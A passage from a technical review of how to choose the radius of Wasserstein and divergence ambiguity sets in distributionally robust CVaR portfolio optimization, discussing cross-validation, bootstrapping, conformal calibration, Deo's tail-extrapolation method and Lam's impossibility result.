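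Risk rises again because a large radius pushes the portfolio towards equal weights, which are a poor choice in this market. Their true objective is about −1.07, compared with about −1.34 for an equal split among the five highest-numbered assets (lower is better). If the ten assets were interchangeable, equal weights would be optimal and a large radius would do little harm to the decision. The radius at which risk starts to rise again therefore depends on the market as well as the method.

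The simulation is also an easy case for CVaR because normal tails are light and, at α = 20%, the tail contains 6, 60 and 600 observations at the three sample sizes.

### Holdout and cross-validation

Real investors cannot compute the true risk, so they have to estimate which radius minimises it. The holdout method sets aside part of the sample for this purpose. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used 20%:

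1. Solve the robust problem on the other 80% of the sample for each of 28 candidate radii from 0 to 0.9.
2. Compute the objective of each resulting portfolio on the 20% held out.
3. Keep the radius with the lowest value, and report the portfolio and certificate already computed from the 80%.

Five-fold cross-validation divides the sample into five parts and runs the holdout method five times, holding out a different part each time. It then averages the five radii and solves the robust problem on the whole sample.

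With holdout, the Wasserstein portfolios tended to have lower true risk than the sample-based ones. They also tended to beat an older robust method whose ambiguity set contains the distributions that pass a goodness-of-fit test. Cross-validation reduced the risk slightly further and made the certificates much more reliable, but took five times as much computation. Averaging probably explains the gain in reliability. A single holdout run sometimes selects a radius close to zero, which leaves the certificate close to the optimistic sample value, but an average of five radii is rarely that small. The averaged radius is also slightly too large for the final problem, because each run tunes it for a sample of size 0.8N. If the best radius shrinks as N^(−1/2), the excess is about 12%.

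Neither method aims at reliability, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that choosing the radius for low risk may sacrifice it.

### Bootstrapping a reliable certificate

For an investor who wants a set reliability, they propose a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one:

1. Draw 50 resamples of N observations with replacement. Each one misses about a third of the original observations, and these form its validation set.
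2. For each resample and each radius, solve the robust problem and estimate the resulting portfolio's risk on the validation set.
3. Take the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds the estimated risk in at least the target share of resamples.
4. Solve the robust problem on the original sample with that radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested reliability targets of 90% and 75%. The Wasserstein certificates noticeably exceeded both targets, so the radii were larger than necessary. They suggest that the procedure is biased because the resamples overlap. Another likely cause is that the certificate has to exceed a noisy validation estimate instead of the true risk. For a fixed decision and a large sample, the gap between the resample's estimate and the validation estimate varies about 2.2 times as much as the gap between the sample's estimate and the true risk, so a margin wide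 enough to cover the first gap is wider than the second requires.

The sample-based solution has no radius to adjust, so they also gave it a certificate by adding a constant to its minimised value, which they set with a variant of the same bootstrap. This certificate closely matched its reliability targets. Neither explanation for the overshoot accounts for this close match, since nearly the same procedure set the constant.

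This result weakens the case for using robust optimization to certify risk. An investor who only wants a number that exceeds the true risk 90% of the time can add a bootstrapped margin to the sample solution's estimated risk. But the margin doesn't change the portfolio, so it cannot reduce the risk. The reason to use robust optimization would have to be that it produces a better portfolio.

Every radius in the simulation, whether chosen for risk or reliability, shrank roughly as N^(−1/2), which is a factor of ten from N = 30 to N = 3,000. The theoretical radius for ten assets shrinks as N^(−1/10), a factor of only 1.6 over the same range. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn think N^(−1/2) is probably the best possible rate, because even a fixed decision's sampling error shrinks no faster.

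How fast the radius should shrink depends on the task. In a second experiment, they used the ball to bound the probability that a given portfolio beats the three riskiest assets, and the cross-validated radius shrank faster. They conjecture that a smaller ball is enough when there is no decision to optimize, because it has to offset only noise, not the optimizer's curse. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) describes a problem, estimating the inverse of a covariance matrix, in which the radius with the lowest expected error shrinks as 1/N.

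### Validation needs tail losses too

Holdout needs tail losses both to find each portfolio and to evaluate it. With N = 1,000, α = 1% and 20% of the sample held out, the validation set has 200 outcomes, so each portfolio's estimated CVaR is the average of its two largest losses. For exponential losses with mean s, this average has a standard deviation of about 0.94s, twice the standard error of the full-sample estimate. Some of this noise cancels because every candidate portfolio is evaluated on the same 200 outcomes, but the choice of radius still depends on which portfolio happened to lose less in its two worst outcomes. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* attributes this kind of instability to the low probability of losses near the threshold.

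Validation can also remove the protection that a Wasserstein ball provides. Suppose a contract fixes decision A's loss at 5, while decision B has rare losses that don't appear in the sample. A robust analyst still chooses A if the radius exceeds 0.05. But every validation set drawn from that sample gives B a CVaR of zero and A a CVaR of 5, so validation selects a radius below 0.05 and the analyst chooses B. Validation can test protection only against losses that have occurred, so it favours too small a radius when the sample has missed the worst ones.

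When the tail is thin but not empty, the simplest remedy is to pool the folds. In five-fold cross-validation, each of the thousand outcomes is held out once, so the analyst can compute a single CVaR from all thousand held-out losses for a given radius, with ten losses in the tail instead of two. The pooled losses come from five slightly different portfolios, so their CVaR is at least as high as the average of the five portfolios' CVaRs. Repeating the split at random makes the result depend less on which folds the worst days fall in, but adds no new tail losses.

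The analyst can also validate at a larger α. At α = 10%, a validation set of 200 has 20 losses in its tail. This works well if the candidate portfolios differ mainly in the scale of their losses. For normal losses, CVaR is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations at α = 10% and plus 2.67 at α = 1%, so portfolios with the same mean rank the same way at both levels. It fails if some portfolios trade frequent small losses for rare large ones. A portfolio that loses 10 with probability 10%, and otherwise nothing, has a CVaR of 10 at both levels. Another that loses 2 with probability 9.5% and 100 with probability 0.5% has a CVaR of 6.9 at α = 10% but 51 at α = 1%. Validation at 10% would favour the second portfolio, even though its CVaR at 1% is about five times as large.

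One variant is to tune the whole problem at 10% and convert the radius to 1%. At order 1, the penalty ε/α should stay proportional to the sampling error. For exponential losses, ε should therefore scale with √α, which reduces the radius by 68%. For a power tail with γ = 2.5, ε should scale with α^0.1, which reduces it by only 21%. The right conversion depends on how heavy the tail is, which is hard to judge from ten observations.

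### Setting the radius by statistical inference

Cross-validation also requires solving the robust problem once per fold for every candidate radius. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) avoid this search in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* by deriving the radius from a statistical test.

They call a decision plausible if it is optimal under at least one distribution in the ball. A larger ball makes more decisions plausible. They look for the smallest radius at which the truly optimal decision x* is plausible with probability 1 − η. To find it, they define the profile function R(x), which is the smallest transport cost of turning the sample into a distribution under which x is optimal. For a smooth convex loss and an unconstrained decision, that means a distribution Q for which the average gradient of the loss is zero:

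R(x) = min over Q of { transport cost from the sample to Q : E_Q[ ∇ℓ(x, ξ) ] = 0 }

The decision x* is plausible exactly when R(x*) is no larger than the radius, so the radius that makes x* plausible with probability 1 − η is the 1 − η quantile of R(x*) over repeated samples. Although x* is unknown, the distribution of R(x*) approaches a limit as N grows, and the analyst can estimate the quantile from that limit.

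Blanchet and colleagues apply this method to the square-root LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. They prove that the square-root LASSO is equivalent to a robust regression problem, with the penalty weight equal to the square root of the radius. With d predictors, their weight grows only as √(log d / N). On simulated and real data, it performed about as well as a weight chosen by cross-validation, without the need to solve the regression repeatedly.

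In large samples, this radius gives a valid confidence region around the best decision, but a CVaR certificate can need a much larger ball. If the decision is fixed, only the threshold t in the CVaR formula is left to optimise, and the best threshold is the VaR. The VaR does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it, so moving only the few observations closest to the true VaR is enough to make it the best threshold for the adjusted sample, even if the sample badly understates the losses further out.

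For exponential losses with mean s, N = 1,000, α = 1% and 95% confidence, the order-1 profile radius is about 0.0019s. It adds 0.19s to the certificate, less than the usual 95% margin of 0.73s (1.645 standard errors). The relative shortfall grows with N, because this radius shrinks as 1/N while the standard error shrinks as 1/√N. An analyst who wants a reliable CVaR certificate should not choose the radius from this condition alone.

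### Learned radii with conformal calibration

An analyst who faces many similar problems can learn the radius from earlier ones. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* replaces the empirical distribution at the centre of the ball with a predicted one, and trains a second model to predict the radius from features such as the sample size and volatility. It then corrects the radius by split-conformal calibration, which uses errors on separate cases to guarantee coverage.

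The correction needs T calibration problems that were not used to train the models. For each one, the analyst computes how far the true distribution lies from the centre and subtracts the predicted radius. The analyst then adds the k-th smallest of these T errors to the predicted radius for the new problem, where k is (T + 1)(1 − η) rounded up. If the new problem is exchangeable with the calibration problems, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1. The ball then contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − η, and the certificate holds with at least the same probability.

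The calibration step requires the true distance for each problem, which analysts rarely have outside simulations. The guarantee also holds only on average across the problems. In a test with 25,000 simulated newsvendor problems and a 95% target, the ball contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time overall, but this rate ranged from 84.4% to 98.3% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. The learned radius already reached 95.6% coverage without the conformal correction.

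In a second test, each portfolio of five assets was chosen using 25 observed returns to minimise mean loss plus CVaR at α = 10%. The table gives averages over 4,000 problems with a 95% target. Regret is the chosen portfolio's true objective minus the lowest achievable value.

| Centre and radius | Average radius | Ball contains the true distribution | Certificate holds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
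| Sample, bootstrapped radius | 0.029 | 0% | 100% | 0.003292 |
| Predicted, learned radius | 0.130 | 80.9% | 100% | 0.003293 |
| Predicted, conformal radius | 0.138 | 95.3% | 100% | 0.003293 |
| Predicted, fixed radius | 1.119 | 100% | 100% | 0.003293 |

The containment figures are rough because they rely on an approximate distance that differed from the exact one by 25% on average in ten test cases. By this measure, the bootstrapped ball never contained the true distribution, yet its certificate always held. So even the smallest radius was larger than needed for a 95% reliable certificate, and the conformal correction enlarged the ball to meet a containment condition that the certificate did not need.

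The correction did not improve the decisions either. The three predicted-centre methods had the same regret although their radii differed by a factor of more than eight, probably because all three radii were large enough to keep the portfolio at or near equal weights. In the newsvendor test, the radius could not affect the order. The predicted centre made the decisions worse there, with regret of 1.22 compared with 0.68 when the sample was the centre.

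Conformal calibration also needs at least 19 past problems for 95% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. A backtest on American industry portfolios and exchange-traded funds had only 12 calibration periods. For 95% coverage, k is 13 × 0.95 rounded up, which is 13, but there were only 12 errors, so the corrected radius is infinite. The theorem would not have applied even with more periods, because successive market periods are not exchangeable.

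Conformal methods can also produce a candidate radius, but without this guarantee. Conformal prediction, applied directly to a sample of losses, raises an estimated quantile enough to cover the next loss with a set probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests using this increase as a starting value for the radius, but warns that a ball of that size need not contain the true distribution, because the method controls only one quantile. This limitation matters for CVaR because losses beyond the quantile can be much larger than the quantile itself.

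In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) lets the radius vary with market conditions, without a finite-sample guarantee. A network learns to predict a high quantile of the forecast error, and further training balances that accuracy against a smaller radius and better portfolio results. In a test on 20 American shares over 515 days, forecast errors fell within the radius 75.5% of the time, against a target of 90%. The portfolio earned 26.3% a year and its worst 5% of daily losses averaged 2.64%, compared with 27.5% and 2.66% for a fixed radius chosen by validation. The learned radius was about a third smaller on average, but the investor gained little from this in the test. The test also made only the mean return robust, so it is not direct evidence about a CVaR objective.

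### Measuring the certificate's coverage

Another approach is to adjust the radius until the certificate holds often enough on validation data. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) does this for a ball around a forecast. The method first uses separate data to find where the forecast gives outcomes too much or too little probability. It then shifts the forecast's outcomes to correct the error, and applies the same shift to every distribution in the ball.

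Their theorem gives a radius at which the shifted ball contains the true distribution with probability 1 − η, for a single outcome between a and b:

ε = (b − a) · [ r + √( log(4/η) / (2m) ) ]

Here m is the number of scenarios drawn from the forecast, and r bounds the error in the estimated correction with probability 1 − η/2. In one of their applications, which plans for power outages capped at 48 hours, the scenario term alone makes the radius 2.2 hours when m = 1,000 and η = 5%. Their theorem concerns expected losses. For a CVaR at α = 5%, the order-1 margin would be 45 hours, almost the whole range, if the loss rises by one for each hour of outage and the forecast needs no shift. Drawing more scenarios easily shrinks the scenario term, but only more data can reduce r.

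Zhou and colleagues instead chose the radius by measured coverage, with a target of 90%. In four simulated problems with a misspecified forecast, regret generally fell as the calibration sample grew. When the forecast had the wrong variance or the wrong tail, their method had lower regret than standard Wasserstein balls around the original forecast or a retrained one. The largest gain over an ordinary ball around the same corrected forecast came in a problem with a rare cluster of very high outcomes. On Indianapolis outage records from 2014 to 2024, regret was also lower and steadier over most of the period, including for severe outages. Much of this improvement comes from correcting a wrong or outdated forecast, so it is weak evidence of how well choosing the radius by measured coverage works when the only problem is a small sample.

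The theorem does not cover a radius chosen this way, and the measured coverage is only an estimate. Suppose an analyst has twelve independent validation batches and accepts a radius if its certificate holds in at least eleven. A radius with a true reliability of only 75% would pass about 16% of the time, and searching for the smallest radius that passes makes accepting an unreliable one more likely.

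For CVaR, each batch must also be large enough to measure the tail. At α = 1%, twelve batches with ten tail losses each require 12,000 outcomes. An analyst with an original sample of 1,000 could instead add those outcomes to it, which would raise the number of tail losses from 10 to 130 and make the choice of radius much less important.

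## How conservative is the guard deep in the tail?

The true and worst-case CVaR both rise as α shrinks, but the worst-case CVaR usually rises much faster. Deo derived both rates for a ball of fixed radius around a continuous distribution, such as a fitted model, rather than around the raw sample.

The analysis uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It shows that, beyond a high threshold, the tails of many familiar distributions follow one of a few simple shapes. Deo considers two. In a heavy tail, P(loss > x) falls roughly as x^(−γ), and CVaR grows as α^(−1/γ). In a light tail, P(loss > x) falls roughly as exp(−x^κ), where κ is 1 for exponential losses and 2 for normal ones, and CVaR grows only as log(1/α)^(1/κ).

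Lowering α from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the true CVaR by 100^(1/3), or about 4.6, when γ = 3. For normal losses, the CVaR rises from 2.67 to 3.96 standard deviations, a factor of about 1.5.

### A Wasserstein penalty outgrows the risk

The Wasserstein penalty is the tail shift ε/α^(1/p), which depends on α but not on the shape of the tail. With p = 1, lowering α from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the penalty by 100, whether the true CVaR grows by a factor of 4.6 or 1.5.

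Deo states the result in logarithms. For a heavy tail with γ > p,

log(worst-case CVaR) / log(true CVaR) → γ/p as α → 0

The worst case eventually grows like the true CVaR raised to the power γ/p, or its cube when γ = 3 and p = 1. For a light tail, the ratio of the worst case to the true CVaR tends to infinity because the penalty grows as a power of 1/α, while the true CVaR grows only as a power of log(1/α).

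The adversary does this by shifting the tail evenly, which doesn't make it decay more slowly. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1%, the order-1 shift is 100. The worst 0.1% of losses start at 27 in Deo's heavy-tailed example and at 3.6 in the light-tailed one, so a shift of 100 is far less plausible in the light-tailed case.

These results concern a single loss, but they apply to each portfolio separately, through the reduction to one dimension that Liu and colleagues use.

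### Divergence balls contain heavier tails

In a chi-square ball, the adversary raises the probability of the most extreme losses. To make losses with original probability b fill the whole tail share α, the adversary must multiply their probability by α/b, which produces a divergence of about α²/b. If the ball has radius δ and α is well below δ, b can therefore be as small as α²/δ. The worst-case CVaR at α then behaves like the true CVaR at a tail share proportional to α².

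For a heavy tail, squaring α doubles the exponent from 1/γ to 2/γ. With γ = 3, lowering α from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the worst case by about 21.5, while the true CVaR grows by a factor of about 4.6. For a light tail, squaring α only doubles log(1/α), so the worst case approaches 2^(1/κ) times the true CVaR, which is about 1.41 times for normal losses and twice for exponential ones. Deo proves both limits for any divergence whose function φ(s) grows as a power s^g with g > 1, with g/(g − 1) in place of 2.

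The exponent changes because the ball contains distributions with heavier tails than its centre. The adversary can mix in a heavier-tailed distribution, which dominates far enough into the tail however small its weight. A chi-square ball of any positive radius around a distribution with tail exponent γ contains distributions with every tail exponent between γ/2 and γ. If γ is below 2, some of these have an infinite mean, so the worst-case CVaR is infinite.

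KL penalises large probability ratios even less. A KL ball of any positive radius around a power tail contains distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst-case CVaR is infinite at every α. The dual formula gives the same answer, because it uses the mean of exp(excess/λ), which is infinite for a power tail at every λ. The worst-case CVaR is also infinite for any tail with κ < 1, because such a tail decays more slowly than an exponential.

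The table applies these results to losses with P(loss > x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1. The radii are not matched for reliability and the levels depend on them, so only the growth down each column is comparable.

| α | True CVaR | Order 1, ε = 0.1 | Order 2, ε = 0.1 | Chi-square, δ = 0.1 | KL, any δ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 | 17 | 8.0 | 20 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 15 | 115 | 18 | 88 | Infinite |
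| 0.01% | 32 | 1,032 | 42 | 407 | Infinite |

A divergence ball around the raw sample gives too low a worst case deep in the tail, because that worst case cannot exceed the largest observed loss. Once α is below 1/N, the worst case stays at that loss while the true CVaR keeps growing as α shrinks. The same KL radius can therefore give an infinite certificate around a fitted power-law tail but a far too low one around the raw sample.

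### How much of the growth is excessive?

Deo measures the penalty against the true CVaR, but the ball is meant to cover sampling error, which also grows faster than the true CVaR. For a power tail with γ > 2 and a fixed N large enough to leave observations in the tail, the standard error of the empirical CVaR grows as α^(−1/2 − 1/γ). The table shows how much each quantity grows when α falls from 1% to 0.01%.

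| Quantity | Power tail, γ = 3 | Exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 4.6 times | 1.8 times |
| Standard error of the empirical CVaR | 46 times | 10 times |
| Order-1 penalty | 100 times | 100 times |
| Order-2 penalty | 10 times | 10 times |

By this standard, the order-1 penalty grows about twice as fast as it should when γ = 3, and ten times as fast as it should for exponential losses. The mismatch disappears as γ approaches 2. The order-2 penalty grows as fast as the error for exponential losses but more slowly than the error when γ = 3, so an order-2 radius that is reliable at 1% may be too small at 0.01%.

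Holding the radius δ fixed also matters, because analysts usually shrink it as N grows. The chi-square exponent doubles only once α is well below δ. With the usual radius of 2.71/N, this requires fewer than about three observations in the tail. With more than that, the chi-square penalty follows the estimated standard error.

Deo notes that an analyst could also shrink the Wasserstein radius along with α to keep the penalty in proportion to the true CVaR. With the order-1 Wasserstein distance, the radius would have to scale as α^(1 − 1/γ). For γ = 3, it would have to shrink by a factor of 21.5 as α falls from 1% to 0.01%. Because the right scaling depends on γ, the analyst still has to estimate the tail.

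### A centre with an extrapolated tail

Deo's alternative puts the tail estimate into the centre of the ball and uses a divergence that excludes heavier tails:

1. Choose an intermediate share α₀, larger than α, that leaves enough observations to estimate the tail. Call the sample's VaR at that share v.
2. Estimate γ from the losses above v. The Hill estimator sets 1/γ̂ equal to the average of log(loss/v) over those losses.
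3. Keep the sample below v, and above it use the fitted tail P(loss > x) = α₀ · (x/v)^(−γ̂).
4. Find the worst-case CVaR over a divergence ball around this distribution, with φ(s) = e^(s−1) − s.

Deo tests whether γ̂ is small enough to indicate a heavy tail. If it isn't, a fitted curve of the form exp(−c·x^κ) replaces the power tail. The final step is a convex problem in three variables, which a solver can handle with simulated draws from the fitted tail.

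Step 4 works because φ grows exponentially and so penalizes large probability ratios heavily. With Deo's radius of 0.1, an adversary who scales up the extreme tail evenly can multiply its probability by about 5 when α = 1% and by about 10 when α = 0.01%. With chi-square at the same radius, the factors are about 22 and 2,000. (Deo's chi-square divergence is half the one defined earlier, so 0.1 corresponds to δ = 0.2 here.) For γ = 3, CVaR grows as the cube root of these factors, so the exponential divergence multiplies it by about 1.7 and 2.2, compared with 2.8 and 12.6 for chi-square.

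In the running example, setting v = 5 leaves three of the twenty losses above it, so α₀ = 15%. The Hill estimate is γ̂ = 1.96, and the fitted tail has a CVaR of 12.5 at α = 10%, which is above the largest observed loss, and 40 at α = 1%. But three losses are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of γ̂ is roughly γ̂ divided by the square root of the number of losses used, or 1.1 here. Raising γ̂ by one standard error lowers the CVaR at 1% from 40 to 18, and lowering it by the same amount makes the CVaR infinite.

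Deo proves that the method preserves the growth rate of CVaR if the true tail has the assumed shape. For light tails, the ratio of the worst-case CVaR to the true CVaR tends to 1. For heavy tails, only the ratio of their logarithms tends to 1. This is a much weaker guarantee, since a worst-case CVaR that is always ten times the true CVaR would satisfy it. Both results hold uniformly over a bounded range of radii and a range of thresholds, so they do not depend on fine tuning. They also hold with estimated tails when α shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where the sample has few or no observations in the tail. However, both results are limits, so they do not guarantee any particular reliability at a given N.

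### How the extrapolated centre performed

Deo first compared methods on a known distribution, P(loss > x) = (1 + x/3)^(−3), at α = 1%. The exponential divergence around the extrapolated centre gave 1.1 times the true CVaR. Chi-square around the same centre gave 1.9 times, and chi-square around a normal distribution with the right mean and variance gave only 0.3 times.

The figure of 1.1 looks better than it is. The distribution approaches its power tail slowly, so extending a pure power law from the worst 10% gives a CVaR 37% below the true one, even with the exact γ and threshold. The divergence ball then raises the estimate by about three quarters, which happens to put it slightly above the true value. The ball was necessary here, but it corrected an error in the assumed tail shape rather than a sampling error.

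In simulations with 500 observations and 100 repetitions, the method's estimate was at least the true CVaR more than 95% of the time, for both a heavy and a light tail. It underestimated the CVaR by at most 25%, while the estimate from a chi-square ball around a fitted normal was sometimes more than 60% too low. At α = 0.1%, where a sample of 500 has on average half an observation in the tail, the method's estimate was still at least the true CVaR about 90% of the time or more across nine combinations of radius and threshold. The thresholds left between about 6 and 77 observations for estimating the tail.

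Deo also replaced 10% of the losses with draws from a lognormal distribution, which the method's assumptions exclude. When the other losses were heavy-tailed, the method's coverage fell to 87–93%, while an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the raw sample covered the true CVaR only 60–70% of the time. The Wasserstein figure is puzzling because, at the stated radius of 0.05, the order-1 formula adds 5 to the empirical CVaR at α = 1%. The true value there is about 7, so the ball should very rarely miss it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against a well-tuned Wasserstein ball.

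The two tests on real data used windows of past losses, with the CVaR of the full data set as the benchmark. For Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, Deo used 30 windows of 200 claims and α = 3%. In 26 of them, the method gave a value no lower than the benchmark and less conservative than chi-square. Successive windows start 60 claims apart and share 140 claims, so the evidence is closer to ten independent trials than to thirty.

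The second test covered an insurer of 48 American industry portfolios, with 5,982 days of returns from 2004 to 2024. The method avoided understating the benchmark in 27 of 30 non-overlapping 150-day windows, and in those 27 it was 30–50% less conservative than chi-square. Both tests had a success rate of about 90%, but an estimate from a calm window may understate a full-sample CVaR that includes a crisis, so some failures may reflect changed conditions rather than too little data.

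Nearly all of these tests estimate the risk of a fixed loss, so the optimizer's curse does not affect them. In the one exception, a trader hedges a call option and must choose how often to rebalance. Frequent trading tracks the option more closely but costs more. In both markets tested, with 200 simulated hedging errors per frequency and α = 1%, Deo's method picked a frequency whose true CVaR was within 10% of the lowest.

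Choosing a portfolio would be harder because the threshold and γ̂ have to be estimated again for every set of weights, so the joint problem is generally no longer convex. The search would also favour portfolios whose tail heaviness the Hill estimator happens to underestimate.

### Does extrapolation bring back model risk?

Analysts use robust optimization to avoid relying on an assumed distribution, but extrapolating the tail assumes one in the region that matters most. The exponential divergence makes this problem more serious because it is designed to exclude power tails heavier than the fitted one. If the true tail is heavier, the true distribution lies outside the ball at every radius.

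Suppose γ̂ = 3 is estimated from 50 losses above v, with α₀ = 10%, giving a standard error of about 0.42. If the true exponent is 2.5, the fitted centre understates the CVaR at α = 0.01% by 43%. Deo's ball with radius 0.1 slightly more than doubles the centre's value, so the certificate still holds. If the true exponent is 2, the centre gives less than a quarter of the true CVaR, and even the corrected certificate is only about half the true value. The chi-square ball at the same radius would multiply the centre's value by about 16, enough to cover this error, so some of the conservatism that Deo removes would have protected against misestimating the tail.

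Every method makes an assumption about losses that the sample does not contain. With a Wasserstein ball, the assumption is implicit in the radius, which almost entirely determines the certificate once α is small. With a fitted tail, the analyst can at least check the assumption against the losses above v. The estimation error also grows slowly further into the tail. With γ = 3 and 50 losses above v, it adds about 22% error to the estimated VaR at 0.1% and about 33% at 0.01%. The empirical CVaR is not useful at those levels unless N is in the tens of thousands.

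The reply is convincing when α is near or below 1/N, because the raw sample then contains almost no information about the tail. It is much weaker when the tail contains dozens of observations, since the analyst can then estimate CVaR without assuming a shape for the tail. Between these cases, fitting the tail at several thresholds and using the heaviest plausible fit would be more prudent than relying on a single γ̂.

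### Other ways to restrain the adversary

Three other proposals change the ambiguity set without fitting a tail. They come from work on expected costs and help less with CVaR than they first appear to.

Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a drawback of higher-order Wasserstein balls. An order-2 ball, for example, excludes every distribution with infinite variance. They replace the average distance moved with a coherent risk measure of the distance, such as CVaR, and call the results coherent Wasserstein metrics. In the CVaR version, the adversary may use any transport plan for which the largest fraction a of the distances averages at most ε. Setting a = 1 gives the order-1 ball, and letting a fall to zero limits the largest single distance to ε.

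Every ball with a > 0 contains some heavy-tailed distributions, but a small a keeps most of their probability close to the data. Li and Mao illustrate this with a sample concentrated at zero, ε = 0.1 and tails of the form (1 + x/c)^(−γ). For γ = 1.5, the order-1 ball contains such a tail if its scale c is at most 0.05. With a = 1%, the limit on c is about 0.0016. The order-2 ball contains no such tail at any scale.

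For the CVaR of a portfolio with unbounded returns, the new ball has a simple closed form. The adversary shifts only the worst share α, so if α is below a, the CVaR of the distance at share a is α/a times the shift. This gives

worst-case CVaR(x) = empirical CVaR(x) + ε · max(1, a/α) · ‖x‖∗

When α is below a, this equals the worst case over an order-1 ball of radius aε, so the penalty still grows as 1/α. In large samples, Li and Mao's finite-sample guarantee requires a radius 1/a times the order-1 radius, which exactly cancels the factor of a. The guarantee also assumes light tails, although the metric is meant to accommodate heavy ones.

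Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the data space into regions and give each its own transport budget. An adversary can then no longer use one region's budget to move observations in another. In the dual problem, each region has its own multiplier λₖ in place of the single λ.

One experiment compared local budgets with a single Wasserstein ball for locating two fire stations, each serving part of a city. Each of the 100 trials used 100 samples, with radii set to contain the true distribution with 70% confidence. The local budgets gave a lower true expected cost in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other. The calibration assumed that the true distribution belonged to a known family, and the method has no analytical finite-sample guarantee yet.

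Local budgets help in the fire-station problem because the cost is zero outside the station's own area, but portfolio losses have no such boundary. Each budget applies to probability that starts in one region and doesn't restrict where it goes, so the adversary can use the budget for ordinary outcomes to turn a tiny fraction of them into extreme losses. At order 1 with unbounded returns, the penalty is therefore the sum of the local budgets times ‖x‖∗/α. That sum must be at least as large as the single radius needed for the same coverage. In the fire-station test, the three budgets add up to 0.404, compared with a single radius of 0.319, so a portfolio certificate with those numbers would have been more conservative. Local budgets could still help with CVaR if losses are bounded, because moving an ordinary outcome into the tail then uses much of its region's budget before it raises CVaR.

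A third proposal limits how much of the probability the adversary controls. In *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, Tsang and Shehadeh mix a share 1 − θ of the empirical distribution with a share θ of any distribution from a chosen ambiguity set. Setting θ = 0 gives the sample problem, and θ = 1 gives the fully robust one. They prove that the combined sets grow steadily with θ exactly when the chosen set contains every mixture of its members with the empirical distribution. Wasserstein and divergence balls around the sample satisfy this condition.

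With an order-1 Wasserstein ball and unbounded returns, the penalty becomes θε‖x‖∗/α, so reducing θ has the same effect as reducing the radius. The proposal makes more difference when the original set is very broad. If the analyst in the running example knows only that no loss can exceed 20, the fully robust CVaR is 20. With θ = 2%, it falls to 12.4 at α = 10%, because the adversary controls only a fifth of the tail. This reduction disappears deeper in the tail, because once α falls to 2%, the adversary controls the whole tail and the worst case is 20 again.

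Tsang and Shehadeh also show that some θ makes the optimal value an unbiased estimate of the best achievable expected cost, if the fully robust value is not too low on average. This θ shrinks roughly as 1/√N or faster, and any smaller θ still leaves less bias than the sample solution. For CVaR, this choice of θ would remove the sample optimum's average optimism but would not make the certificate reliable, because an estimate that is right on average can still often be too low.

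## Does it beat simpler repairs?

An investor who distrusts the minimised empirical CVaR has several simpler options than robust optimization. The investor can use the sample solution anyway, penalise a norm of the weights, penalise the estimate's standard error, or ignore the data and hold equal weights. Some of these options are equivalent or close to robust problems. When returns are unrestricted, optimizing over an order-1 Wasserstein ball is exactly equivalent to penalising a norm, optimizing over a small chi-square ball is nearly equivalent to penalising the standard error, and optimizing over a very large Wasserstein ball usually leads to equal weights. The main question is then whether any of these repairs improves on the sample solution.

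### Lam's impossibility result

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, judges a decision by its gap, which is its true risk minus that of the best decision x*. He considers any repair with an adjustable strength ρ that gives the sample solution at ρ = 0. This strength is √δ for a chi-square ball and ε for an order-1 Wasserstein ball. If ρ shrinks to zero as N grows, then in large samples the sample solution has the lowest average of f(gap) over repeated samples, for every convex function f that never decreases. No choice of ρ therefore improves the average gap, the average squared gap or the average of the worst few per cent of gaps.

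Lam assumes that the number of decision variables stays fixed as N grows, that the true risk is smooth around x*, and that the decision responds smoothly to both the data and ρ:

x̂ − x* ≈ Y/√N + ρK

Here Y is a normal random vector with mean zero, and K is the fixed direction in which the repair pushes the decision. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the true risk at x*, then

gap ≈ YᵀHY/(2N) + ρ²·KᵀHK/2 + ρ·KᵀHY/√N

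The YᵀHY term is the sample solution's own gap. The KᵀHK term is the gap the push would add by itself, and it is positive. The cross term can have either sign, but it averages zero for any given size of the sample solution's gap, because Y and −Y are equally likely and produce the same gap. The push is as likely to increase the sampling error as to reduce it, so it makes the gap larger on average and more variable.

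If ρ shrinks faster than 1/√N, the repair makes no difference in the limit, and if it shrinks more slowly, the harm from the push dominates. The usual chi-square radius of 2.71/N makes ρ about 1.65/√N, so the harm and added noise are of the same order as the original gap. The theoretical Wasserstein radius for ten assets shrinks only as N^(−1/10), so the harm eventually becomes much larger than the gap the repair was meant to reduce.

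The result seems to contradict the finding that a suitable ridge penalty, a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, always lowers the expected error of a linear regression. Lam replies that this reduction is of order 1/N², while the gap is of order 1/N.

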